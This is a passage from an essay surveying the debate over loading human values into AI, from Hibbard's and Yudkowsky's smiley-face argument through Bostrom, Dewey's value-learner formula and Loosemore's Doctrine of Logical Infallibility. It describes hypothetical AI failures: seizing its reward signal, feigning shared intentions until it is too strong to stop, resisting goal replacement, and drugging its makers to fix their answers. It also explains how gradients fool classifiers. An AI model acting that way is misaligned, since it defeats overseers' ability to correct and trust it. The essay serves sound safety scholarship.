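| The same pictures, after more training | 0.01 | 1 billionth of a gram | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Living faces fixed in a smile | 0.97 | 5 kg | 1,400 | 1,358 |

The detector's scores for a person and a picture differ by only 0.01, which someone reading them might think unimportant. The machine makes pictures because each one takes so few resources. More training lowers the score of each picture to 0.01, so the detector now separates pictures from people as clearly as Hibbard could want, but the machine still gets a far higher total score by making pictures. To make people the better choice, the detector would have to score each picture below about 0.00000000000001,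 and do the same for every other object the machine could make with so few resources.

Part of the problem comes from adding up the scores. A machine that maximised the average score would have no reason to choose a picture scoring 0.01, although it would still choose the one scoring 0.98. Hibbard's proposal had some protection against this problem, because he had warned in 2001 against reducing a machine's values to a single number and planned for his detector to use voices and body language as well as faces. Yudkowsky's smile detector is a much simplified version of Hibbard's.

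If the detector is perfect and gives every picture a score of zero, the best remaining choice in the table is a living face fixed in a smile. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI behaves well while it is weak, because pleasing its programmers is the only way it can produce smiles. Once it has better means, it tears off a face, wires it into a permanent smile and starts making copies. More training examples would not help, because the detector makes no mistakes. The problem is that the programmers wanted people to be happy but gave the AI one of the signs of happiness as its goal.

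### Hibbard's change of view

Yudkowsky presented the argument to AGI researchers at their 2011 conference. His paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), argues that the problem is solvable, though not by any simple design, and recommends that a machine learn human values in detail and then refine what it has learned. In a longer version, he returned to Hibbard's view that no superintelligence would be stupid enough to make such a mistake, and replied that people call an action stupid when it ranks low in their own preferences.

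In a 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard conceded a different error. He wrote that an AI built to value people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejected the smiley-face argument and now considered it moot.

The error Hibbard admitted is close to the second failure in *Magical Categories*. The AI in his note can recognise a satisfied person, but it goes wrong because changing people is the easiest way to satisfy them, much as fixing a face is the easiest way to get a smile. He never accepted that a superintelligence would mistake a picture for a person. Despite the disagreement, Yudkowsky's institute gave a prize to the paper that replaced Hibbard's old proposal and, according to his website, made him a research associate in December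 2012.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

In 2022, Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, used the example of image generators to question how much a learned version of human values would miss. The generators produced convincing human faces with nothing important left out, although nobody had written down what a face is. Grace suggested that if a machine can learn something that intricate from examples, it might learn human values well enough too. Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) had made a similar observation about a network that sorted images into pornographic and safe for work. The post described the network as having an abstract understanding of the category, which allowed it to "imagine" the most pornographic images possible.

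Critics replied that a face generator turns random numbers into an image resembling the photographs it learned from, not into the most face-like image possible. Setting all those numbers to zero, their average value, produces an ordinary face. A machine that pursues a goal would instead use what it had learned to search for whatever its detector scores highest. Someone who wants an excellent essay has the same problem, since being able to write typical essays does not guarantee being able to recognise the best one.

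Researchers had already run this kind of search on image classifiers. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* describes using simulated evolution to find images that a network would score highly. Some of the images evolved pixel by pixel, and others came from a second network that drew more regular patterns. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified the resulting images as familiar objects with at least 99.6 per cent confidence. People could not see those objects in the images, one of which was a patch of white noise that a network classified as a lion.

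A 2024 essay, *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains why such images are easy to find. To train a classifier, a computer works out how its error, L, would change with each of the network's parameters, θ, and moves them a small step, η, in the direction that reduces the error. The same calculation works for the pixels of an image, x:

Training the network: θ → θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Fooling the network: x → x + η × ∂L/∂x

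The first line makes the network better at classifying images, and the second changes an image so that the network classifies it worse. Anyone who can train the network this way can therefore also look for its mistakes.

These results support Yudkowsky on the first of the two failures he described. A network can classify ordinary photographs well and still give its highest scores to things that nobody would put in the category. The white noise was unlike anything in the training photographs, as the smiley faces would be. But the experimenters could set every pixel, which is easier than rearranging matter, and a detector that also used voices and behaviour would be harder to trigger with a meaningless pattern. The experiment is also consistent with Grace's claim, which was that a learned model can capture a complicated subject, not that every detector can withstand a search for its errors.

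Some of Grace's defenders argued that a machine need not search for the highest score. An image generator can use a classifier to steer towards faces while staying close to the kinds of images it has seen, and the faces come out looking normal. A planning system might work the same way, steering towards good outcomes while staying close to plans it knows to be realistic. One critic answered that this works for faces because the training images are full of them. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered towards faces, would produce something nightmarish or fail. A machine that stayed close to familiar plans would have the same trouble with a task unlike anything people had done. One defender replied that people manage to plan for unfamiliar futures, and that a machine could too if it kept retraining on the plans it had simulated.

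The same critic thought that the problem would remain even if many tireless human judges, rather than a learned detector, scored every outcome. The judges could score only what they saw, and for a hard enough task, faking success might be easier than achieving it. To prevent this, fooling the judges would have to be at least as hard as doing the task.

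## Proposals for getting human values into a machine

Most of these difficulties would disappear if someone could name a goal that stayed good however powerfully a machine pursued it. For more than two thousand years, philosophers have argued about what is good, so Muehlhauser and Helm asked what would happen if a machine applied some of these philosophers' theories across the whole universe.

### The Golem Genie

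Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that appears and says it will return in fifty years. Whoever meets it then must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce forever. If nothing is ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone proposes to it. They call it the Golem Genie, after a creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories follows its orders too exactly, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

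The genie has two properties, superpower and literalness. Superpower lets it reshape the world by methods nobody would expect. Literalness means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and acts in ways that people would find contrary to common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm expected a superintelligence to share both properties. Loosemore later argued that literalness was incompatible with superintelligence.

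One proposal is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure. What the machine would then do depends on how its programmers define pleasure. Neuroscientists have found "hedonic hotspots" in the brain that add pleasure to other sensations. If the programmers defined pleasure as activity in these hotspots, the machine might alter people's brains so that they felt the greatest possible pleasure while lying still on the ground. If the programmers counted any reward signal as pleasure, the machine might build trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal at its maximum.

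Other theories do no better. A machine that aimed only to minimise human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. One that aimed to satisfy people's desires would find that the desires conflict, between people and within each person, and that it is easier to make everyone want to lie on the ground than to satisfy the desires they already have. Adding rules does not help much. A machine would try to get round a rule that stood outside its goals, just as Omohundro's chess robot would try to get past barriers around its code. If the rule is part of the goals, the programmers still have to define words such as "harm" and "human".

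Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they could not show that every moral theory would fail. They left out Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and many others, and invited readers to test them. The experiment's result also depends heavily on the genie taking instructions literally, since a genie that cared what people meant by "pleasure" would leave their brains alone. The tests therefore show that these theories are unsafe as complete written instructions, but not that a machine would have to treat them that way.

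Apart from the genie, the paper cites an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed, and the others gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. If people know their own preferences this poorly, they are unlikely to list them accurately for any machine.

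### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the name perverse instantiation to the outcome that the genie produces, in which a machine satisfies its stated goal in a way that defeats its makers' intention. His examples are short:

| Final goal | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyses our facial muscles into permanent smiles |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
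| Make us happy | Implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains |
| Avoid the pangs of bad conscience | Removes the part of its own mind that produces guilt |
| Maximise its future reward signal | Seizes the signal and fixes it at the maximum |

Bostrom doubted that electrodes would be the most efficient way to make people happy. A superintelligence might instead copy human minds into computers, give them the digital equivalent of a drug, and replay one ecstatic minute forever. Like Yudkowsky with the Outcome Pump, Bostrom held that ruling out bad outcomes one at a time does not make a goal safe.

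Bostrom then imagined a reader objecting that a superintelligence would surely know that nobody had meant this. He granted the point: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." But its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code. It therefore has only an instrumental reason to care what they meant. For example, it might study their intentions so that it could pretend to share them until it was too strong for anyone to stop.

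This reply assumes the machine already has the goal of making people happy, in some sense of "happy" that electrodes would satisfy. Bostrom's chapter on acquiring values is about how a machine could come to have any such goal.

### Ways of acquiring values

The chapter begins with a problem of timing. A machine that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent happiness or justice. A superintelligent machine could represent them easily, but by then it would have a reason to resist any change to the goal it already had. *Superintelligence 20*, a guide from an online reading group on the book, suggests that programmers could not wait until the machine understood human values before switching it on. The machine would probably learn these concepts by interacting with the world, and it would need some goal while doing so.

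In explicit representation, programmers write a complete utility function into the code from the beginning, without addressing the timing problem. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so programmers would ultimately have to define it in terms of arithmetic and memory addresses. Bostrom compared values to vision, which feels effortless only because people are unaware of how much computation their brains do. He thought programmers might be able to specify a goal such as calculating pi, or perhaps a limit on the machine's use of resources, but he judged the method "hopelessly out of reach" for human values.

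Evolution has produced creatures with human values at least once, which suggests that a similar process could produce a machine with them. Programmers would supply a population of programs and a test, then repeatedly vary the programs and keep those that scored best. But a program might pass the test in a way nobody intended, and a test that captured everything people care about would already be a solution to the problem. Bostrom also worried that the process might create and discard huge numbers of minds capable of suffering, which he called mind crime.

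In reinforcement learning, a machine tries to maximise a reward signal over time. A backgammon program, for example, learns which positions tend to lead to a win. Bostrom argued that this is learning about instrumental values, because the final goal of maximising reward never changes. A sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore take control of the reward signal, a failure known as wireheading.

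People do not seem to acquire their values in any of these ways. Bostrom described a simplified alternative, associative value accretion, in which a creature begins with a few simple preferences and a disposition to form new ones from experience. For example, a newly hatched chick inherits a disposition to stay close to a moving object, and what it sees on its first day determines which object. Human genes do not contain the concept of another person's well-being. The brain learns the concept, and some inherited mechanism attaches value to it rather than to an unrelated concept, such as that of a flowerpot.

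Copying this arrangement is attractive because programmers would have to supply only the mechanism, which could be much simpler than the values it produced. Bostrom feared that a rough copy would acquire different values from the same experiences. The machine might also switch the mechanism off to protect the goals it had so far, which would be useful if it had already acquired the right values and not yet acquired others. One participant in the reading group asked why a machine would switch the mechanism off when people do not. Part of Bostrom's answer is that a person is not well described as a utility maximiser, so the danger depends on how close the machine is to being one.

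Motivational scaffolding addresses the timing problem by giving the machine a simple temporary goal while it develops better concepts, which the programmers then use to write the goal they really want. But the temporary goal is a final goal while the machine has it, so the machine may resist having it replaced. To reduce this risk, the programmers could hold back the machine's ability to plan and deceive while its other abilities grew, or make accepting the replacement part of the temporary goal. Bostrom thought the method might have considerable promise, but warned that it could become an excuse for putting off work on safety.

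Another proposal is to copy a human brain into a computer. If engineers could do this, the copy would already have human values, which they might adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs. Experiments on such minds would raise serious ethical objections. A further proposal is to build a system from many agents, which might behave well because of how its designers organised it. For example, a panel of unimproved agents could test each improvement on a few others before the rest received it.

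In a stricter version, every two workers have one police agent, every two police agents have a supervisor, and so on. N workers then need N/2 + N/4 + N/8 + ... overseers, which never exceeds N, so supervision at most doubles the resources needed. Bostrom was unsure whether the weaker agents at the top could keep control of the cleverer ones below. He thought, though, that software would give supervisors powers no human ruler has had, such as restoring a subordinate to an earlier state.

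### Dewey's formula

Value learning, which Bostrom considered potentially the best solution, uses the machine's intelligence to find out what it should value. He imagined a machine whose final goal is to realise a set of values that someone has described in a sealed letter. The machine has not read the letter, but it knows something about people and can guess that they are more likely to want less suffering than to want every lake covered in plastic bags. It also has a reason not to turn the planet into computers while it investigates, since doing so might destroy something that matters under the values in the letter.

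The mathematics comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. It is easiest to understand as the last of three formulas for the value of an action *a*:

Reinforcement learner: Σ P(h | a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

Observation-utility maximiser: Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

Value learner: Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

Here *h* is a possible history of everything the machine does and observes, up to its final step, *m*. P(h | a) is the probability the machine assigns to that history if it takes action a, given what has happened so far. The first formula adds up the rewards, r, that the machine receives in each history. The second replaces them with a utility function, U, which someone still has to write. U scores the whole history, so it can give a low score to one in which the machine tampers with its own senses. In the third formula, the inner sum runs over all candidate utility functions, and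 P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given h.

Suppose Marcus's computer is unsure which of two utility functions is correct (the numbers below are invented). U₁ counts only pleasure, while U₂ also gives weight to consent. The computer assigns a probability of 0.3 to U₁ and 0.7 to U₂. The dopamine drip scores 1,000 on U₁ and −1,000 on U₂, and better medicine scores 100 on both. The computer can act at once or ask its makers first, and it expects their answer to settle which function is correct.

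Use the drip: 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × (−1,000) = −400

Provide medicine: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 100

Ask, then act on the answer: 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100 = 370

The computer chooses to ask. In the last line, it expects to hear "pleasure" with probability 0.3 and then use the drip, and to hear "consent" with probability 0.7 and then provide medicine. Each history has its own values of P(U | h) because, as *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent weights a future by the beliefs about utility functions it would have in that future. The choice also depends heavily on the scales of the two functions. If U₂ scored the drip at only −100, using the drip at once would be worth 230, more than twice as much as medicine, even though the computer would still consider U₁ probably wrong.

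Now suppose the computer could drug its makers so that they always answered "pleasure". If its rule for P(U | h) takes the answer at face value, U₁ has a probability of 1 in that history and the drip is worth 1,000, so the computer drugs them. If the rule treats a drugged answer as no evidence, the probabilities stay at 0.3 and 0.7, and the computer gains nothing by drugging them. Armstrong called this problem motivated value selection. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls it "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, and compares it to someone who decides he never wanted the grapes he cannot reach.

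Bostrom's version of the formula tries to tie the right utility function to facts about the world:

Value of *a* = Σ P(w | E, a) × [Σ P(C(U) | w) × U(w)]

The formula uses possible worlds, *w*, instead of histories, and E is the machine's evidence so far. C(U) is the statement that U satisfies a value criterion, which in the story means that U matches the letter. The criterion has to refer to the letter as it was at a particular time, or the machine could replace the letter with an easier one. The programmers then have to define time, and referring to a clock would not be enough if the machine could move the hands. Bostrom conceded that even with a good criterion, no computer could consider every possible world separately, so the machine would need shortcuts.

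Bostrom described several candidates for the criterion. Yudkowsky's would have the machine pursue an abstract property that its programmers are trying to describe when they talk about friendliness. The machine would treat what they say as evidence about the property, so it could correct for a typing error or even confusion in their thinking. Bostrom's own "Hail Mary" would have the machine do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would probably want. Paul Christiano proposed defining the right utility function as the one a particular person would write down after working with an unlimited computer. The machine would need only a mathematical definition of that person's brain, based on many measurements, rather than a working copy. Bostrom called his own idea and Christiano's "half-baked".

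Petersen objects that a value learner does not really learn its final goal. To improve a goal, a machine needs some further standard to judge it by, and that standard is then the real final goal. In value learning, the standard is the value criterion, which never changes. Bostrom similarly wrote that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". If the programmers choose a bad criterion, the machine therefore has the same reason to defend that mistake as it would have to defend a badly written utility function.

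### A procedure in place of a list

Someone still has to decide what the machine should value, and Bostrom thought it would be reckless to do so by choosing a moral theory directly. No theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and earlier generations were confident that practices such as slavery were acceptable. Even someone sure that only pleasure matters would have to decide whether two exact copies of a happy brain state contain twice as much pleasure as one. Bostrom preferred "indirect normativity", in which the programmers specify a method for arriving at values and the machine works out the result.

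His main example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under CEV, the machine would carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act only where it could predict what people would want under these conditions and where those wishes largely agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to prevent something than to impose a particular vision of the good. People's wishes about their own wishes would count too, so the machine could disregard an alcoholic's desire to drink if the alcoholic would rather not have it.

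Muehlhauser and Helm also recommended this general approach. They hoped that people's values after reflection might be simpler and more consistent than their present ones, and so easier to specify. As a first step, they suggested looking for a hidden utility function in the brain system that handles deliberate planning, since habits and other systems may cause many of people's inconsistent choices. They did not know which method of extrapolation to use, how far different people's values would converge, or whether a machine could do the calculation without causing harm.

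Bostrom saw a political advantage in CEV. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist might both accept it, because each believes that better-informed people would come to share their view. The programmers would also have no more say over the result than anyone else, but they would have to decide whose wishes to include initially. Bostrom suggested beginning with all living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add others. But if the machine acts only on broad agreement, a minority could prevent it from protecting animals or digital minds.

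Bostrom also considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right. This would avoid the question of whose wishes count, but it could kill everyone. If morality required the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, the machine would convert all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. He said he would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the machine convert the remaining hundred billion galaxies.

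A simpler instruction would be to do what the programmers mean. Bostrom thought that if anyone knew how to code "Do What I Mean" in a general and powerful way, the machine would need no other goal. But when he tried to define it, he arrived at what people would choose if they were better informed and had more time to think, which is very close to CEV.

In his 2015 essay on value loading, Yudkowsky asked why a superintelligence could not simply work out its own goals. He answered that a machine can do its own moral reasoning only if someone first defines the framework for it. He also wrote that there were "no proposed full solutions even in principle". This was eleven years after he proposed CEV, so he evidently did not consider it a full solution.

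### How much they expected to write by hand

Of these authors, Muehlhauser and Helm came closest to assuming hand-written goals. After considering machines that learn ethics from examples, they concluded that "goal system designs must be explicit to be safe". Even so, they did not want to write out human values in full, and recommended deriving them from people's preferences. Their definition of literalness is ambiguous. A genie that "recognizes" only precise rules sounds unable to understand anything else. But they explain the comparison with a superintelligence by saying that common sense would not guide how it pursued its goals, and such a machine might still understand common sense.

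In the 2015 essay, Yudkowsky's failure case is a machine that learns its goal from labelled examples, so it does not depend on hand-coding. Bostrom rejected hand-coding human values outright, and most of his methods get the values from somewhere other than the code. He expected programmers to write the part that determines which values the machine acquires, such as a reward signal, a disposition or a value criterion. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage (2015) compared Bostrom's superintelligence to a genie that would "do what we asked, not what we wished we had asked". This is a fair description of the machine's behaviour, but Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence should easily come to understand human intentions, and that the difficulty lay in making it act on them.

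He also thought that the programmers should ideally install the right motivation before the machine could fully represent human concepts. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose criticism *Superintelligence 20* reprints, thought this made the problem look much harder than it was. Davis argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need to understand their morality well, and he could not see why it would then be difficult to make the machine follow that morality. He suggested choosing some admirable people who had died, letting the machine read their biographies, and telling it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He specified dead people because the machine could not change their minds. A member of the reading group answered that the machine could rewrite the biographies, and another replied that a well-written goal would refer to the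 people themselves.

Davis admitted that his instruction would be useless until a machine had a very powerful understanding of people. His method therefore needs a period in which the machine understands the instruction but cannot yet prevent anyone from giving it. Bostrom did not rule this out. He suggested that programmers who want a machine to do what is morally right might first give it an ordinary adult's command of language, and then rely on that to explain what "morally right" means.

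## Loosemore's argument that a superintelligence would correct a misread goal

Davis expected that any machine that could manipulate people would also understand their morality, and he thought this would make it easy to instruct. Loosemore had gone further in 2012 in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", his reply to Marcus. He argued that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would misunderstand most other subtle things. It might not know that a million amps would burn out its circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at an enemy. "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat," he wrote. He reasoned that a machine this confused throughout its development would never have become powerful.

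The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called the same tension the "singularity paradox": people fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. He said researchers often give this as the main reason for thinking humanity may be in danger. Loosemore thought it was a reason to reject stories about such machines. He could not reject them by doubting superintelligence itself, because he and Goertzel had argued that an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever more intelligent machines, was probable.

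Loosemore's 2012 argument works well against the idea that a superintelligence would misunderstand people. To overpower humanity, a machine would need considerable insight into what people want and how they react, and with that insight it would know that nobody had asked for a drip. Bensinger accepted this but replied that the machine could know it and not care. Loosemore complained that he had never made the claim Bensinger was attacking. If Bensinger did misread him, the mistake was understandable, because the article describes a machine that "could not understand the difference" between pleasure and a drip. Loosemore then rewrote the argument without that language.

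### A machine that contradicts its own description

The new version, which he posted in 2013 as a comment on Bensinger's blog, begins with a machine that understands its goal. The machine tells its makers that it wants to bring about a certain class of results, X, and describes X in words. The makers check the description against the machine's goal code and find that the two agree. Later, the goal code prescribes an action that violates every feature of X that the machine listed.

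Suppose X is human happiness, and the machine has said that happy people are active, see their friends and can refuse what they do not want. It then announces that it will strap everyone to a drip. By Loosemore's account, the machine knows that this plan is inconsistent with its past behaviour and results from a design flaw. It also knows that the plan would have the kind of consequences it has always tried hardest to avoid, and that it could prevent them by turning itself off for a small software update, but it goes ahead anyway. Loosemore found this incoherent because the machine's conduct conflicts with its own description of its goal, regardless of whether the drip is desirable.

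One LessWrong commenter suggested that the goal code had always aimed at something other than X, called Z, and that the machine had described Z badly because it was lying, not yet very intelligent, or simplifying for its makers. The drip would then be consistent with Z. Loosemore replied that this was a different scenario from the one his opponents had described, in which the machine sincerely believes it is making people happy. He recalled Muehlhauser describing such a machine on a radio show.

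Loosemore set similar limits in the discussion of the 2015 essay. The scenarios are supposed to show that a machine will go wrong even if its makers do their best to make it friendly, so he was not interested in a machine that nobody had tried to give empathy. He compared such a machine to a bridge whose designers had not tried to make it hold a person's weight. He thought he could assume that the makers had included any obvious safeguard that would prevent the disaster.

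This makes his argument narrower than it first appears. It doesn't cover cases where the makers try to load happiness but load something else, which were the cases that mostly worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But the wording of some scenarios suggests Loosemore's reading. Muehlhauser's FAQ describes the machine that puts people in jars as "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity". A critic who accused Loosemore of switching between two meanings of "benevolence" conceded that it was a poor word for a machine that merely maximises happiness.

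### Canonical Logical AI

In his March 2014 AAAI paper, Loosemore extended his criticism to three scenarios and gave them mocking names. He called Marcus's dopamine drip and Muehlhauser's jars the Maverick Nanny, Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiley faces the Smiley Tiling Berserker, and Omohundro's resource-hungry chess robot the Gobbling Psychopath. He thought people believed in all three because they assumed that every future intelligent machine would have the same type of design, which he called Canonical Logical AI.

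The core of such a machine stores its knowledge in symbols, or "atoms", that represent things in the world. Logical machinery joins the atoms into statements, such as "dopamine causes pleasure", gives each statement a degree of truth, and derives new statements from them. Each atom has a clear meaning of its own, and none contains active machinery that could make combinations of atoms behave unpredictably. A neural network can serve as the machine's eyes, but the core cannot work like one.

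A second component, the motivation and goal management system, decides what to do. It holds goals written in the same form as the machine's other statements, breaks them into subgoals, and uses an expected utility function to rank possible results. Loosemore saw this as an extension of means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in a problem-solving program around 1960. That program compared the current situation with the goal and looked for steps to reduce the difference.

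With such a design, Marcus's computer would start with the goal "maximise human pleasure", find the statement that dopamine causes pleasure, and derive the subgoals of manufacturing dopamine, manufacturing needles and attaching people to them. The utility function would give the result a very high number, and the machine would begin. The computer may know a great deal more about pleasure, but it would not check the plan against that knowledge. In the 2015 version, Loosemore added that machines of this type are supposed to take their goals so literally that they act on "peculiar interpretations of forms of words".

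His opponents assumed part of this design, though not all of them assumed the logical core. They described machines that maximise expected utility, and Muehlhauser and Helm wanted goal systems to be explicit. But Omohundro's argument covered robots of any design, and the smile detector in Yudkowsky's example is a neural network. A machine that contains no explicit statements could still search for whatever scores highest, and that search produces the smiley faces. Showing that logic-based AI is brittle therefore does not rule out the scenarios.

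Loosemore had a stronger case when he complained that the predictions were too confident. Nobody had built a general intelligence of the canonical type, and he remarked that zero "is not a good number to quote" in support of claims about how such machines will inevitably behave. He later said that every AI developer he spoke to at the Stanford symposium had ruled out using a utility function and a stack of goals to run a real system. This is his own account and he does not name the developers, but it fits the doubts of the participant in the Open Philanthropy conversation who expected the first AGI to be a kluge. This evidence about what engineers would build does not show how a maximiser would behave if someone built one.

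Loosemore also overstated what one of his opponents believed. In the 2015 essay, he says Omohundro was convinced that every AI will become a psychopath "no matter how well it is designed". But Omohundro thought careful designers could prevent this, and the passage Loosemore quotes from him begins "Without special precautions".

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore traced the fault in these machines to the history of logic in AI. The simplest reasoning program starts from axioms and adds only what it can prove from them. That is too rigid for the real world, so researchers let their programs withdraw statements and work with probabilities. But according to Loosemore, people who speculate about future machines still assume that those machines will treat any conclusion they reach as final, as the simplest program does. He named this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

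Under the doctrine, most of the machine's conclusions will be uncertain, and it may give one a probability of 0.9. But when evidence appears that the conclusion is unsound, the machine cannot consider that its own reasoning might have gone wrong. In the version he put online in July 2014, Loosemore contrasted this with the practice of real developers, who "put sanity checks into their systems all the time". He thought his opponents wrote as if a single number rising above a threshold would permanently commit a machine to putting people in jars.

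Loosemore argues that a machine as intelligent as its makers would correct a misread goal because it would know several facts about itself. The table below lists these facts on the left and applies each one to the dopamine drip on the right.

| What the machine knows | What it could mean for the drip |
|---|---|
| Many abstract terms have no sharp boundary in the world | A sedated person on a drip may not be an example of a "happy" one |
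| New information can overturn present beliefs | A constant supply of dopamine may not keep people happy |
| Its probabilities contain errors | The drip may be less likely to work than it calculated |
| Engineers may revise its reasoning methods, with unexpected effects on its conclusions | The next version of its planner might reject the drip |
| Limited resources force it to cut searches short | A better plan may lie just beyond the point where it stopped |

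Some invented numbers show how a machine that took these facts seriously would respond to a protest. Suppose its planner misreads instructions 5 per cent of the time. The programmers object to 1 per cent of the plans that follow a correct reading and to 99 per cent of those that follow a misreading. Once they have objected to the drip, the probability that the planner has misread them is

(0.05 × 0.99) ÷ (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.84

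A sensible machine would stop and ask what they meant, whereas one that followed the doctrine of logical infallibility would keep the figure at 0.05 and order the needles.

To show that his opponents held the doctrine, Loosemore imagined the programmers telling the Nanny that its reasoning could err and that the drip plan was a perfect example. He argued that the scenario makes sense only if the Nanny replies, "I don't care." He also pointed to literalness, a property Muehlhauser and Helm gave their Golem Genie. In the AAAI paper he says that literalness "looks like" a clear statement of the doctrine, and in the 2015 essay he says that it is one. He later reported that Omohundro had readily agreed, in conversation at the symposium, that the doctrine was implicit in the machines Omohundro described. Loosemore is the only source for this, and he does not say how he explained the doctrine to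 Omohundro.

Muehlhauser and Helm had said that the genie's behaviour would violate what feels like common sense to humans. Loosemore considered this a distraction because it made the dispute sound like a contest between human common sense and some greater kind. He thought the conflict lay entirely inside the machine, which would have to tell itself both "I know I am fallible" and "I must behave as if I am infallible."

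### The argument in steps

Put together from the 2014 and 2015 versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. The machine in each scenario is intelligent enough to overpower humanity.
2. A machine that intelligent knows that its reasoning can go wrong, and knows how.
3. It also has overwhelming evidence that its plan is an example of its reasoning going wrong. Its makers are telling it so, and the plan conflicts with everything else it knows about human happiness.
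4. It carries out the plan regardless.
5. It could do this only if its design made it treat its own conclusions as beyond correction.
6. A design of that kind contradicts what the machine knows about itself, and no coherent intelligence could tolerate so large a contradiction.
7. So the machine in the scenario could not exist. A real attempt to build it would produce either something too unintelligent to be dangerous or something that repaired its own design.

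The argument needs the third premise, that the machine has strong evidence against this particular plan. Knowing in general that one makes mistakes does not lead to a contradiction, because everyone acts on conclusions that may be wrong. A doctor who knows that one diagnosis in twenty is mistaken still has to prescribe something. Loosemore says this in the 2015 essay, where he lists the evidence against the plan separately from the machine's knowledge that it can make errors.

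The third premise depends on what counts as an error. In the imagined conversation, the programmers tell the Nanny that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example of faulty reasoning. Yet most of the facts in Loosemore's list are about whether the drip would produce pleasure, or whether some other plan would produce more. Only the vagueness of abstract terms affects the goal itself, and only when the goal contains a term such as "happy". If the programmers wrote a utility function that measures dopamine levels, the machine can know every fact on the list, calculate that it has probably misread their intentions, and still correctly find that the drip scores highest.

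Loosemore's critics focused on this step. A LessWrong comment, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, rewrites the Nanny's answer so that the Nanny accepts the evidence and updates its conclusions, but finds that those conclusions have little to do with its goals.

### The gardener and the flamethrower

Loosemore thought that such replies missed his point, and in the 2015 discussion he explained it again with a superintelligent gardener whose goal is to pick some strawberries. Its planning component concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The gardener can predict that the strawberries will reach the kitchen as smears of charcoal, and it can hear the people there protesting. It knows that bad programming has led to this plan. If it has no safe mode and its design forces it to carry out the plan despite knowing all this, it is obeying the Doctrine of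 Logical Infallibility.

Loosemore's gardener differs from Marcus's dopamine drip because the gardener's planner fails by the gardener's own standard. If the gardener's utility function counts strawberries that arrive in the kitchen fit to eat, the flamethrower scores zero, and a machine that calculated expected utility correctly would reject it without needing to doubt its own reasoning. If the function counts strawberries that are no longer on the plant, the flamethrower may score very well, and the planner has worked correctly. Marcus's computer resembles this second case, because its planner succeeds by a standard nobody would want. Everyone in the debate could therefore agree that the gardener is defective without agreeing about the computer.

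### Two readings of the doctrine

In the same discussion, a commenter noticed that Loosemore seemed to be describing two different machines. An overconfident machine does something foolish because it cannot doubt its conclusion that the action is correct, while a compelled machine sees that the action is foolish and does it anyway. The commenter thought "infallibility" was a good name for the first machine's condition, but that "inevitability" would suit the second better.

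Loosemore replied that in both descriptions he had meant something very close to the compelled version. He did not think the difference mattered much, because the people who thought up these machines had never been clear about how they were supposed to work inside. He had only wanted a short label for behaviour that those people themselves predicted, so it baffled him when they denied believing in the doctrine. He compared it to naming the state of a friend with schizophrenia who, when well, could explain that certain thoughts were false and that she would find them completely convincing when she was ill.

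Loosemore's essays support reading the machine as either indifferent or overconfident. In the AAAI paper, the Nanny answers its programmers with "I don't care", which suits a machine that sees the problem and is unmoved by it. In the 2015 essay, the Nanny justifies its indifference by appealing to the doctrine, which guarantees that whatever it has concluded is right. Only an overconfident machine would answer like that. The same essay describes a machine that regards its conclusions as "sacrosanct", so readers who took the doctrine to be a claim about overconfidence had support in the text.

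Whether the machine contradicts itself depends on the reading. An overconfident machine that also knows it makes mistakes holds two beliefs that cannot both be true. Loosemore appeals to a lesson from introductory AI courses, that a large contradiction in a logical system will spread until it brings the whole system down. The lesson comes from classical logic, in which any statement follows from a contradiction. But a compelled machine holds only one of the two beliefs. It believes that its plan is a mistake from its makers' point of view, and its motivation system carries out the plan anyway. A belief and a motive can conflict without making any statement both true and false, as they do in a smoker who wants to quit.

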